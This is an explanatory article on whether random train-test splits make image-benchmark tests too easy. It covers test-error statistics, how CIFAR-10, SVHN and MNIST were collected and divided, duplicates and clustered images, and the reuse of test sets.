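# Random train-test splits in image benchmarks and whether they make the test too easy

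## What a test set measures and what a random split guarantees

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers train it on thousands of pictures with correct labels, called the training set, using an algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on further labelled pictures called the test set. Error is the remainder, so 93% accuracy means 7% error. An image benchmark is a public collection of labelled pictures with a fixed division into training and test sets, which lets different groups compare their classifiers on equal terms. CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used, has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

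Most benchmark makers gathered one collection and then set aside part of it, often at random, as the test set. Supporters of the random split point out that it makes the test images a fair sample of the collection. Critics reply that pictures from one collection resemble each other, and are sometimes copies, so a classifier may do well on the test but fail on pictures from elsewhere. Both sides rely on the same statistical point, that a test score estimates accuracy on the population from which the test images were drawn.

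### Why researchers hold images back

Accuracy on the training images is almost no evidence of how well a model will do on new ones. A program that stored every training image with its label could look up the answers and make no mistakes on those images, but it would have no way to classify new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online deep-learning textbook, says that high accuracy on the training set "means nothing". Memorization is a realistic concern, because modern neural networks have enough adjustable numbers to fit even random labels on large collections.

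Richard Duda and Peter Hart complained in a 1973 textbook that early experimenters often designed and tested a classifier on the same data (quoted in Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Holding some images back for testing became standard practice in machine learning only in the late 1980s.

### Population error and test error

Suppose the pictures come from some source, for instance everything that a particular web search and a particular set of labelling rules could have produced. Write $D$ for that source, as a probability distribution over pictures $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $f$ for the classifier. The population error of $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a random picture from $D$:

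$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the whole source. What researchers can compute is the test error, the share of mistakes on a test set $S$ of $n$ pictures:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

For a large enough test set, the test error is close to the population error if two conditions hold. The test pictures must be i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed: each one is a separate draw from the same source. And the people who built $f$ must have done so without using $S$, a condition that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call arguably the core assumption of machine learning. Each test picture then works like the toss of a weighted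 coin that lands on "mistake" with probability $L_D(f)$. Averaged over all the test sets that chance might have produced, the test error equals the population error, and the typical deviation (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L_D(f)\,(1-L_D(f))}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy on 2,000 test images, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points. Recht and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3% using the Clopper-Pearson method. This interval includes every value of the population accuracy that a statistical test at the 5% level would not reject. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the method is exact but often gives a wider interval than necessary. The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly drew new test sets and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the population accuracy.

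A test set of 10,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, narrows the interval around 90% to roughly 89.4% to 90.6%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many images. If the accuracy isn't known in advance, the test set has to be large enough for the worst case, an error of 50%, where the variance is highest. For that case, *Generalization in Classification* gives 10,000 images as the size needed to be 95% confident of landing within one point. A stricter calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at every sample size, not just very large ones, and gives about 15,000 in its one-sided form.

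Many published improvements are smaller than a point. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues examined, one scored 97.1% with an interval of 96.8% to 97.4%, and another scored 96.9% with an interval of 96.5% to 97.2%. Those intervals overlap. (A direct comparison of two models on the same images can be sharper than the separate intervals suggest, because a picture that one model finds easy is usually easy for the other as well.)

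Researchers can test the theory by drawing a second test set from the same source. A classifier should score the same on both, up to sampling error. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts that error at no more than one percentage point either way for 10,000 images, with 95% confidence.

### Random and class-balanced splits

Dataset makers shuffle a finite set of images and split it in two, rather than drawing images one at a time from an abstract source. Ideally they would split it in three and leave the third part unused for years as a second test set, but Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of web photographs.

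A random split rules out any systematic difference between the training and test images, so they share the dataset's oddities in about equal measure. *Design-based individual prediction* (2023) develops this idea without assuming anything about where the data came from. Researchers who make the random selection themselves know its probabilities, and an error estimate based on those probabilities is valid by design, whereas an i.i.d. model of the data may be false. With a random split of 60,000 images, researchers can therefore estimate, without further assumptions, how often a model trained on a random 50,000 of those images errs on the other 10,000.

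Any claim about a wider source also requires assuming that the 60,000 images were i.i.d. draws from it. Shuffling cannot make this true, because it depends on how people gathered the images. *Cross-validation*, a chapter of the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes the i.i.d. assumption as common in theory but rarely true in practice.

Many benchmarks use a class-balanced random split, in which each class is split separately so that it has a fixed number of test images. CIFAR-10, for example, has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images for each of its ten classes. Balancing changes little at that scale, since an ordinary shuffle would also give each class about 1,000 test images, typically within 30 or so. It matters much more when a class is rare. If a collection of 50 images includes only five of a rare class, a random test set of ten will contain none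 of them about 31% of the time, making it impossible to measure accuracy on that class.

scikit-learn's developers say they added balanced splitting to get around such practical failures and not to solve a statistical problem. They also note a side effect: balancing makes repeated splits more alike, and so hides some of the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. For a single benchmark score there is one more consequence. The score refers to a source with the benchmark's class proportions. CIFAR-10 accuracy is accuracy in a world where frogs are as common as cars.

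### What the guarantee leaves out

A test score measures performance only on data from the source that the dataset makers sampled. For MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, that source is a mixture of two groups. The US standards agency NIST had taken its training digits from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students. Hardt and Recht recount that the creators of MNIST mixed the two groups and split the mixture again. A score on MNIST therefore measures how well a classifier reads more digits from the same mixture, whereas a score on the original split measured how well it carried over from employees to students. *Machine Learning Automation Toolbox (MLaut)* (2019) similarly argues that a good test result on one hospital's data may justify predictions for that hospital's future patients, but that predictions at another hospital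 need a different argument.

Related images cause a subtler problem. In an invented example, someone photographs five terriers and five spaniels, ten times each, to train a classifier that tells the two breeds apart. A random split by photograph puts 80 pictures in the training set and 20 in the test set. Each dog has about eight pictures in training, and the chance that any of the dogs has all ten of its pictures in the test set is about one in ten million. One classifier has learned to recognize the individual dogs from details such as a red collar on a terrier or a torn ear on a spaniel. It matches every test picture to a dog from the training set and scores 20 out of 20. Another has learned the shape of the muzzle and the texture of the coat, and scores 18.

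Then the photographer splits the same hundred pictures by dog, with eight dogs for training and one terrier and one spaniel for testing. The muzzle classifier again gets 18 out of 20. The collar classifier finds no match for either test dog and can only guess. It makes the same guess for all ten pictures of a dog, so it can only score 0, 10 or 20, with an average of 10. That average is half its score on the first split, where it was the better model.

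The 20 out of 20 was still a correct measurement. It estimates accuracy on new photographs of these ten dogs, which is what a kennel owner sorting an album needs, but it is not a reliable estimate for other dogs. The pictures are a reasonable i.i.d. sample of photographs of these ten dogs, but a poor sample of terrier and spaniel photographs in general, because they come in clusters of ten photographs of the same dog.

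Clusters also spoil the confidence interval. If each dog contributes $m$ pictures, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the classifier's mistakes on two pictures of the same dog, the variance of the score for new dogs is larger than the i.i.d. formula implies by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten pictures per dog and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so a hundred test pictures carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding more pictures of the same dogs does not help much.

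Real collections have this structure too. An animal walking past a wildlife camera triggers a burst of nearly identical frames, which is why *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) calls a random split by image "not a safe default" for such data. The effect on scores can be modest. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), which used motion-sensor recordings rather than images, the same network scored 0.967 (where 1 is perfect) when recordings from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.935 when they could not.

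Researchers may have known about the problem since the first train-test split. Around 1960 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, in what Hardt and Recht think may be the first use of separate training and test data. Benchmarks of web photographs rarely record which person or object each picture shows, so the related images researchers can most easily find in them are near-duplicates, which show the same shot or scene with a different crop, colour or scale.

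Finally, the guarantee requires a classifier developed independently of the test images, which is hard to ensure while a popular benchmark remains in use. Researchers usually try to protect this independence by tuning their models on a third part of the data, the validation set, and using the test set only once, at the end. But the test set is public, researchers publish their scores on it, and later groups build on the models that scored well. Hardt and Recht write that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

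Scoring many models on the same test set does limited harm if the models don't depend on it. If 10,000 research groups each fixed a model without looking at a test set of 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality would put all 10,000 scores within about 2.5 percentage points of the models' true accuracies, with 95% confidence. Using test scores to choose models is more dangerous. Hardt and Recht describe an extreme case with two classes, in which many classifiers guess at random and those that happen to beat 50% on the test set are combined by majority vote. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 test images, the vote would score about 57% on the test set but do no better than chance on new images.

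On a test set of $n$ images, the worst-case distortion from $k$ rounds of feedback grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for models that were not adapted to the test set. Researchers do not build classifiers by combining random guessers, though, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that real models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, which makes much tighter bounds possible. Measuring how much reuse has inflated benchmark scores, an effect called adaptive overfitting, requires new test images.

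## How CIFAR-10 and SVHN were collected and divided

The documentation for CIFAR-10 describes how the images were collected and how the test images were separated from the rest. The documentation for SVHN, a benchmark of digits from house-number signs, describes the collection but not the division, and the published counts are hard to reconcile with a random split.

### Tiny Images, the parent collection

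CIFAR-10 is a small, cleaned-up part of the Tiny Images collection. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many pictures a computer must store to recognize an object by finding the most similar ones. They needed pictures of nearly everything, so they started with every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

To build the Tiny Images dataset, the team's software sent 75,846 nouns to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, over eight months. It downloaded up to 3,000 images per noun, for a total of 97,245,098. The team then deleted single-colour images and duplicates within each noun's results, which left 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns, or 1,056 per noun on average. About 1% of the nouns returned no images.

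The software shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. Torralba and colleagues had shown that people could sort colour photographs of that size into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen or highway, and get more than 80% right. A 32-by-32 colour picture is a list of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and the whole collection fitted on one hard disk.

The labels were poor because each picture was labeled only with the noun used to search for it, and search engines often return pictures that have little to do with the query. The team checked 3,526 images by hand and found that label accuracy dropped after about the hundredth search result and settled at around 44%.

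Duplicates also remained in Tiny Images. The team had compared images only within the results for each noun, because finding copies across nouns in a collection that size was "non-trivial". A photograph returned for both "airliner" and "jumbo jet" could therefore be included twice.

### The students and their instructions

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, trained a model on two million of these pictures without labels, then wanted to test whether what it had learned would help with recognizing objects. The test needed reliable labels, so Krizhevsky, working with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, picked ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

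The team paid students by the hour, so that nobody gained by rushing, and gave each student one class. The student went through all the pictures that Tiny Images held under the class name and then under its hyponyms, the more specific nouns that WordNet lists beneath it, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for "ship". The hyponyms were needed because the team wanted 6,000 good pictures per class, and no single noun had more than about 3,000, many of them mislabeled. Since the search term already served as a rough label, the student only had to remove pictures that did not belong.

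The main test in the instruction sheet, which Krizhevsky reprints, was whether the student would be quite likely to give the class name if asked for a single basic word for the main object in the picture. Students were told that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out. They were to reject line drawings, cartoons and any picture with two or more equally prominent objects, even if all of the objects belonged to the class. They could keep a fairly photorealistic drawing. They were not to reject a picture because of an odd viewpoint, a partly hidden object or a cluttered background, and were asked to include some of each.

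Afterwards the researchers checked every label themselves. They defined the classes so that no picture could belong to two of them. Pickup trucks, for example, count as neither automobiles nor trucks.

Under these rules, students usually rejected pictures they hesitated over, so CIFAR-10 has a larger share of clear photographs of one object than the web pages it came from. CIFAR-10 accuracy therefore measures how well a model classifies pictures that a careful student found easy to name.

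### What the ten classes contain

Recht and colleagues identified the noun used to search for each CIFAR-10 image. Every image has a pixel-for-pixel match in Tiny Images, so they could find the noun by searching for the closest image. They list the 25 most common nouns in each class, and those 250 nouns account for more than 95% of the dataset. The table gives the most common noun in each class and the share of the class that came from searching for the class name itself. The shares are calculated from their published percentages of the whole dataset.

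| Class | Commonest search noun | Share of class | Share from the class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | stealth bomber | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| automobile | coupe | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| bird | cassowary | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| cat | tabby cat | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| deer | elk | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| dog | pekingese | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| frog | leopard frog | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| horse | arabian | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| ship | passenger ship | 7.8% | 3.1% |
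| truck | dump truck | 8.9% | 6.5% |

About 550 of CIFAR-10's 6,000 airplane images came from searches for "stealth bomber" and another 480 from searches for "stealth fighter", together about one in six. Searches for "tabby cat" and "tabby" supplied a third of the cat images. Ostriches, emus, cassowaries and other flightless birds make up about 35% of the bird class, and more than 40% of the frog images came from search terms for toads.

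These proportions are a by-product of which nouns WordNet lists, how many usable pictures the search engines returned for each noun, and how many of those the students accepted. They also determine what the source $D$ behind a CIFAR-10 score contains. A score of 95% on the airplane class is therefore accuracy on this particular mix of airplanes, including its stealth bombers, and accuracy on airplanes in general may differ.

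The random split should have put about 92 of the 550 stealth bombers, give or take eight, in the test set and the other 460 or so in the training set. A classifier therefore trains on many stealth bombers, and they are about as common in the test set as in the training set.

The lists also contain many near-synonyms. The horses include "lipizzan", "lippizan" and "lippizaner", three spellings of one breed, and the dogs include "pekingese", "pekinese" and "peke". The automobiles include "station wagon", "estate car", "beach wagon" and "shooting brake". Search engines may well return the same photograph for two spellings of a word, and Torralba and colleagues had not looked for copies across nouns. Some nouns don't fit their class, such as "nougat" and "bedspread" for cats and "door" for automobiles. One likely explanation is that Tiny Images contained the same cat picture under two nouns and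 the search for the closest image picked the wrong one.

### Removing duplicates and drawing the test set

The instruction sheet tells students not to worry too much about duplicates and near-duplicates: they should reject a picture if they are pretty sure it is a duplicate, but the researchers would remove the rest later. Most of the work therefore fell to an automatic comparison. Krizhevsky measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ with the L2 norm, which treats each picture as a list of 3,072 numbers and computes

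$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Two images counted as duplicates if the distance between them fell below a threshold. Krizhevsky does not give the threshold but describes it as loose enough to catch "re-saved JPEGs and the like" as well as perfect copies.

Pixel distance works well for finding copies of the same file and badly for finding the same shot with a different crop. Suppose someone saves a photograph a second time and the compression changes each of its 3,072 pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by 3. The distance between the two versions is $3\sqrt{3072}$, or about 166. Now suppose a picture is black on the left and white on the right, and the boundary shifts by one pixel. Only 96 of the 3,072 values change, but each changes by 255, so the distance is about 2,500, even though a person would easily recognize the same image. A threshold high enough to match these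 two pictures would allow a typical difference of 45 per value, and would probably also remove many unrelated pictures of pale airplanes against pale skies.

The last step was to divide the CIFAR-10 images into training and test sets. According to the 2009 report, the training set received 5,000 randomly selected images from each class. Krizhevsky writes on the benchmark's download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, that the test batch contains exactly 1,000 randomly selected images from each class and that five training batches hold the remaining 50,000 in random order. Both accounts describe a class-balanced random split of individual images, and neither mentions any attempt to keep pictures from the same noun, website or photographer in the same set.

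Removing duplicates before splitting was sensible, since a perfect clean-up would have left nothing to leak from one side to the other. But the split offers no second line of defence. If two copies of a picture survived in the same class, the chance that one landed in the test set and the other in the training set was

$$2\times\frac{1000}{6000}\times\frac{5000}{5999}\approx 28\%$$

If a CIFAR-10 test image had one copy left in the dataset, there was an 83% chance that the copy was in the training set, because five sixths of the images went there. Recht and colleagues later found that some copies had remained.

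### How CIFAR-100 differs

CIFAR-100 also has 60,000 images, but in 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Krizhevsky describes the collection method as identical to that of CIFAR-10. One looser rule let students keep pictures that showed several of the objects when the class name was plural, as with "orchids" or "bottles".

The classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so that researchers can use one set as counterexamples for the other. Pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out, have a class of their own here. The 100 classes also form 20 groups of five similar ones, called superclasses. The reptiles, for instance, are crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle. (Krizhevsky admits on the download page that mushrooms, which sit under "fruit and vegetables", aren't really either.)

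CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so accuracy estimates for a single class are much less precise than CIFAR-10's. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points for one CIFAR-100 class and about 1.3 points for one CIFAR-10 class. Overall accuracy is equally precise for both datasets, since each test set has 10,000 images.

CIFAR-100's link to Tiny Images is also a little less certain than CIFAR-10's. The download page offers a file, made by Sivan Sabato, that gives the position of each CIFAR-100 image in Tiny Images, with a special code for images that are not from Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues found no such images in CIFAR-10.

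### Why the creators withdrew Tiny Images

Torralba and colleagues automatically copied the search terms for Tiny Images from WordNet, which contains slurs. In June 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane published an audit, *Large image datasets*, which showed that Tiny Images used racist terms as labels and counted the pictures under some of the offensive ones. The audit also lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as derived from Tiny Images. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that Tiny Images contained pornographic pictures taken without consent.

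On June 29, 2020, the three creators announced in a letter that they had taken the collection offline for good. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, calls the decision a direct result of the audit. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprints part of the letter, in which the creators blame the automated use of WordNet nouns. They saw no way to repair the collection because 80 million pictures are too many to inspect, and people often can't tell what a picture shows at 32 by 32 pixels. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. According to Fox News, the letter gives the number of nouns as 53,464, compared with 75,062 in the original paper.

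The withdrawal of Tiny Images was unrelated to duplicates or data splits, and it did not extend to CIFAR-10. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021) still lists the benchmark with its standard split and a warning that pictures from the web may contain sensitive material. However, the withdrawal makes the original collection procedure harder to repeat. In 2018, Recht and colleagues used the same nouns to collect new test pictures from Tiny Images, which researchers who respect the creators' request can no longer do.

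### House numbers from Street View

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) grew out of Google's effort to read building numbers in its street photographs so that it could place addresses more accurately on its maps. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, a 2011 paper by Netzer, Wang and colleagues at Google and Stanford, introduced the benchmark as a harder successor to MNIST's handwritten digits.

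Netzer and colleagues downloaded a very large number of Street View pictures from urban areas in various countries. A house number fills only a small part of such a picture, so they ran a detector, a program that slides a window across the picture and scores how much each patch looks like a house-number sign. A patch counts as a find if its score is above a chosen threshold. A high threshold gives few false alarms but keeps only the signs that are easy to detect, so they set it low to reduce that bias.

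Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, screened the patches, 99% of which did not show a house number. When a patch did show one, they typed in the number and drew a box around each digit.

SVHN was released in two forms. One has the signs in their original size and colour, with the boxes, and the other resembles MNIST, with one digit per picture. To make the second form, the researchers extended each box into a square, so that resizing would not distort the digit, and scaled the square to 32 by 32 pixels. Parts of neighbouring digits therefore often show at the edges. The original digits range from 9 to 403 pixels in height, with a median of 28, so scaling enlarges many of them and leaves them blurred. When some of the researchers tried to read digits that their best model had got wrong, they correctly read 82% of those up to 25 pixels high and all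 of those above 100.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists the numbers of signs and digits in each of the three subsets. The last column below is the number of digits divided by the number of signs.

| Subset | Signs | Digits | Digits per sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 33,402 | 73,257 | 2.19 |
| Test | 13,068 | 26,032 | 1.99 |
| Extra | 202,353 | 531,131 | 2.62 |

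### Why the extra digits are easier

Netzer and colleagues collected the extra subset because neural networks and similar models improve with more training data. Screening was slow when only 1% of patches were house numbers, so they raised the detector's threshold considerably for the extra signs. The share of patches that were house numbers rose fivefold, which implies roughly one in twenty. At that rate, workers would have had to look at about 4 million patches to find 202,353 signs, compared with about 20 million at the original threshold.

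The higher threshold also excluded about half the signs that the detector would otherwise have found. These were the signs it scored lowest, which tend to be faint, oddly placed or surrounded by clutter. The extra digits are therefore easier than those in the other two subsets, as the dataset's creators acknowledge. *Dynamic Capacity Networks* (2015), which tested a model on whole signs, reports that most extra signs are centred with little background, whereas test signs vary more in position and have more clutter around them.

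*Dynamic Capacity Networks* pools SVHN's training and extra signs and sets aside a random 5,000 for validation. Extra signs make up 86% of the pool, so roughly 4,300 of the 5,000 should be easy, and a model will tend to score higher on this validation set than on the test set.

### What is known about the SVHN test set

Netzer and colleagues say only that SVHN's training and test subsets both came from a large number of Street View images, and they give no rule for deciding which signs went where. Stanford's official download page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, gives no rule either, and the Hugging Face card only repeats the sizes. These sources do not support the assumption researchers sometimes make that the split was random, as for CIFAR-10.

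The counts in the table speak against it. If someone had shuffled the signs and dealt them out at random, the training and test signs would have nearly the same average number of digits. Numbers in SVHN have one to five digits, and with an average near 2.1 the standard deviation can be at most 1.8. The typical chance difference between the two averages would then be at most

$$1.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{33402}+\frac{1}{13068}}\approx 0.019$$

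The actual difference is 0.20, more than ten times as large, so something other than chance separated the two groups. The signs may have come from different cities or from separate runs of the detector. In the extra subset, a change in threshold went along with a change in digits per sign. *Dynamic Capacity Networks* also reports a "large discrepancy" between SVHN's training and test pictures, but its sample images compare the test set only with the extra set, so they are weak evidence about the ordinary training set.

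The gap's effect on scores is unclear. Most researchers use the single-digit pictures, and the number of digits on the sign may make little difference to a model that is given one digit at a time, apart from the slices of neighboring digits at the edges. But SVHN lacks the guarantee that random selection gives CIFAR-10. A researcher who reads an SVHN test score as accuracy on more signs like the training signs has to assume that the two groups are alike, and they differ in at least one respect.

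There is less reason to worry about digits from the same sign. Stanford distributes the full signs as one picture per house number, with boxes around the digits, in separate archives for training, test and extra. Assuming that the single digits were cut from the archive of the same name, as the dataset's description implies, all the digits in one picture are in the same subset, so a model cannot train on the 1 of a house number and then be tested on the 6 from the same picture, with the same paint and shadow.

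The 26,032 digits in the SVHN test set come from 13,068 signs, about two per sign. If a model's mistakes on two digits from the same sign had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of its score would be about 1.5 times the i.i.d. value, and the test set would measure accuracy about as precisely as 17,000 independent digits.

Neighbouring houses may have number plates of the same make, photographed by the same camera in the same light, and two Street View pictures may even show the same sign from slightly different positions. Netzer and colleagues do not mention keeping such signs on the same side of the split. But they describe their source pictures as randomly selected, and if they drew them thinly from many cities, few signs would have a neighbour in the collection. The official page lists only a file name for each sign and the position, size and label of each digit, so outside researchers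 have no direct way to check for neighbours or divide the signs by street.

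## The case for dividing a collection at random

The main argument for a random split is that it makes the training and test images alike apart from sampling error, so a low score must come from the model or its training. The SVHN test digits, by contrast, may differ from the training digits in ways that nobody recorded, so a researcher whose model does badly on them cannot be sure why.

Suppose a model gets 99% of its handwritten training digits right and 85% of its test digits. If the digits were split at random, the researcher can conclude that the model has fitted the training digits too closely, and can try more data or a simpler model. If the test digits were written by different people, there is a second possible explanation for the gap. The model may read the training writers' digits very well but fail on the test writers' digits because it never saw some of their habits in training,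 such as putting a bar through the seven.

### How MNIST mixed two groups of writers

LeCun, Cortes and Burges built MNIST from digits collected by NIST. NIST's training digits, written by Census Bureau employees, were much cleaner and easier to read than its test digits, written by high-school students. On the benchmark's download page, *The MNIST Database*, they explain that sensible conclusions require a result "independent of the choice of training set and test", so they had to mix the two groups.

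*Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains the reasoning. A model could score well on NIST's own split by learning the training digits well or by coping with the change of writers, and nobody could tell how much each had contributed. MNIST let researchers study the first ability separately.

But LeCun and colleagues split the students' digits by writer rather than at random. NIST had scrambled these digits, about 58,600 in all, but had recorded who wrote each one, so the MNIST team could sort them by writer. They put the first 250 students in the training set and the other 250 in the test set. They then filled each set to 60,000 with Census digits, which NIST had stored writer by writer, starting from the first digit for training and from digit 35,000 for testing. They published only 10,000 of the test digits, half from the students and half from the Census.

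Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, matched the MNIST digits to their NIST originals. The last Census digit in the training set is number 30,949, which leaves a gap of about 4,000 digits, the work of some forty people, before the first one in the test set. So no Census employee wrote digits for both sides either. (Yadav and Bottou also found that the students' digits come first in the test file. The download page has the order the wrong way round.)

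MNIST mixes two populations of writers but puts all of each writer's digits in either the training set or the test set, which makes it a group split. Each student wrote about 117 digits, so a shuffle by image would have put almost every student in both sets, and a model could have scored higher by learning how a particular student writes a 4. MNIST is the best-known example of mixing sources to get a fair test, but it is therefore not a precedent for shuffling images without regard to who made them.

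Keeping writers together can also make the measured error less precise. Only 48 people wrote the Census half of the test set, about 104 digits each. By the formula for clustered pictures, a correlation of 0.05 between a model's mistakes on two digits by the same person would make the variance for that half about six times the i.i.d. value. Yadav and Bottou are not very worried, because the Census digits are so clean that they add little to the total error.

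### Taking the choice away from researchers

When a collection is divided at random, nobody has to decide how hard the test set should be or which difficulties it should include. If people choose the test images by judgement, a group whose new model is good at faint digits has an incentive to believe that faint digits matter, and a critic can build a test that every model fails.

Researchers have compared random splits with adversarial ones, which deliberately make the training and test data differ. According to *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that random splits gave a fuller picture of what a speech-recognition model could do.

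A random split offers this protection only if the dataset makers draw it once, before they see any scores. If a model gets 90% of a 60,000-image collection right, a researcher who draws 20 random test sets of 10,000 images and reports the most favourable one will gain about half a percentage point on average, by luck. Krizhevsky prevented this for CIFAR-10 by publishing one fixed split.

### Repeating the split to measure luck

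When everyone uses the same fixed split, a model may come first because it happens to suit those test examples, and nobody can tell from only one split. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, measured how often this happens, using language data instead of images.

One study examined nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that mark each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The taggers were published between 2000 and 2018, and each had claimed the best result on the same fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles from a collection called the Penn Treebank. Three no longer ran properly. The other six ranked in the published order on the fixed split, and every difference between them was statistically significant.

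Gorman and Bedrick then shuffled the sentences into 20 new random splits, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and retrained all six taggers on each one. They compared pairs of taggers with McNemar's test, which uses only the words that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. Two equally good taggers would each get about half of those words right. Because running 20 tests makes a false positive more likely, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

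The table compares each tagger with the one ranked just above it. The last two columns show in how many of the 20 random splits the higher-ranked tagger was significantly better. OntoNotes contains much of the same text, re-annotated.

| Taggers compared | Lead on the fixed Penn Treebank split (percentage points) | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
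| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not. The lead was about 170 words out of 130,000 on the fixed split, and the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS in two of the 20 Penn Treebank splits and 14 of the 20 OntoNotes splits. The strict threshold cannot fully explain this, because two smaller leads passed it almost every time on the Penn Treebank. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger's advantage was "overfit to the standard split" and advise researchers who want to show that a system is the best to add tests on random splits.

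Those splits are not quite i.i.d. samples, however. Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the fixed one, and Gorman and Bedrick suspect this is because they shuffled by sentence. In the fixed split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and only once in the test set. Shuffling would spread that document's sentences across the training and test sets, so a tagger could be tested on a word it had learned from the same document. This is the same problem as with the dog photographs. Repeating the split doesn't help, since all 20 splits have this flaw.

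Repeating the split also takes a lot of computation. Gorman and Bedrick single out Flair, the only neural network among their taggers, as needing substantial computing resources to retrain, and warn that many researchers may not have them.

### Ranking models on the same images

Many defenders care less about the exact score than about which model is better, and a shared test set answers that question more precisely. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of test images that only the first classifier gets wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second gets wrong. Yadav and Bottou give the condition for concluding, with 95% confidence, that the first is worse:

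$$n_{12}-n_{21}\;\ge\;1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}$$

In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 mistakes on 10,000 images, and their separate confidence intervals overlap. But only the first is wrong on 40 images and only the second on 10, and the difference of 30 is well above the required 12. The advantage of this paired comparison grows when researchers reuse the test set many times. After a correction for 50 experiments, the interval around the first classifier's 2% error extends half a point on each side, too wide to tell the two apart. The paired result would still hold as one of about 4,500 comparisons, provided the researchers had chosen all of them in advance.

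Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think comparing models would be hopeless if each research group collected its own test images by a published procedure instead of sharing a test set, because even carefully repeating a procedure changes the scores by more than the gap between rival models.

Moritz Hardt has made the fullest defence of the held-out method. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he examines why it succeeds when statisticians had good reason to expect it to fail. They recommended keeping a test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. In an article of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that results often don't carry over to the real world. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10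 alone. But benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and they guided a decade of real progress in image recognition.

Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies do not, and that rankings are therefore the main scientific product of a benchmark. The claim that rankings carry over is empirical and depends on comparisons across many datasets.

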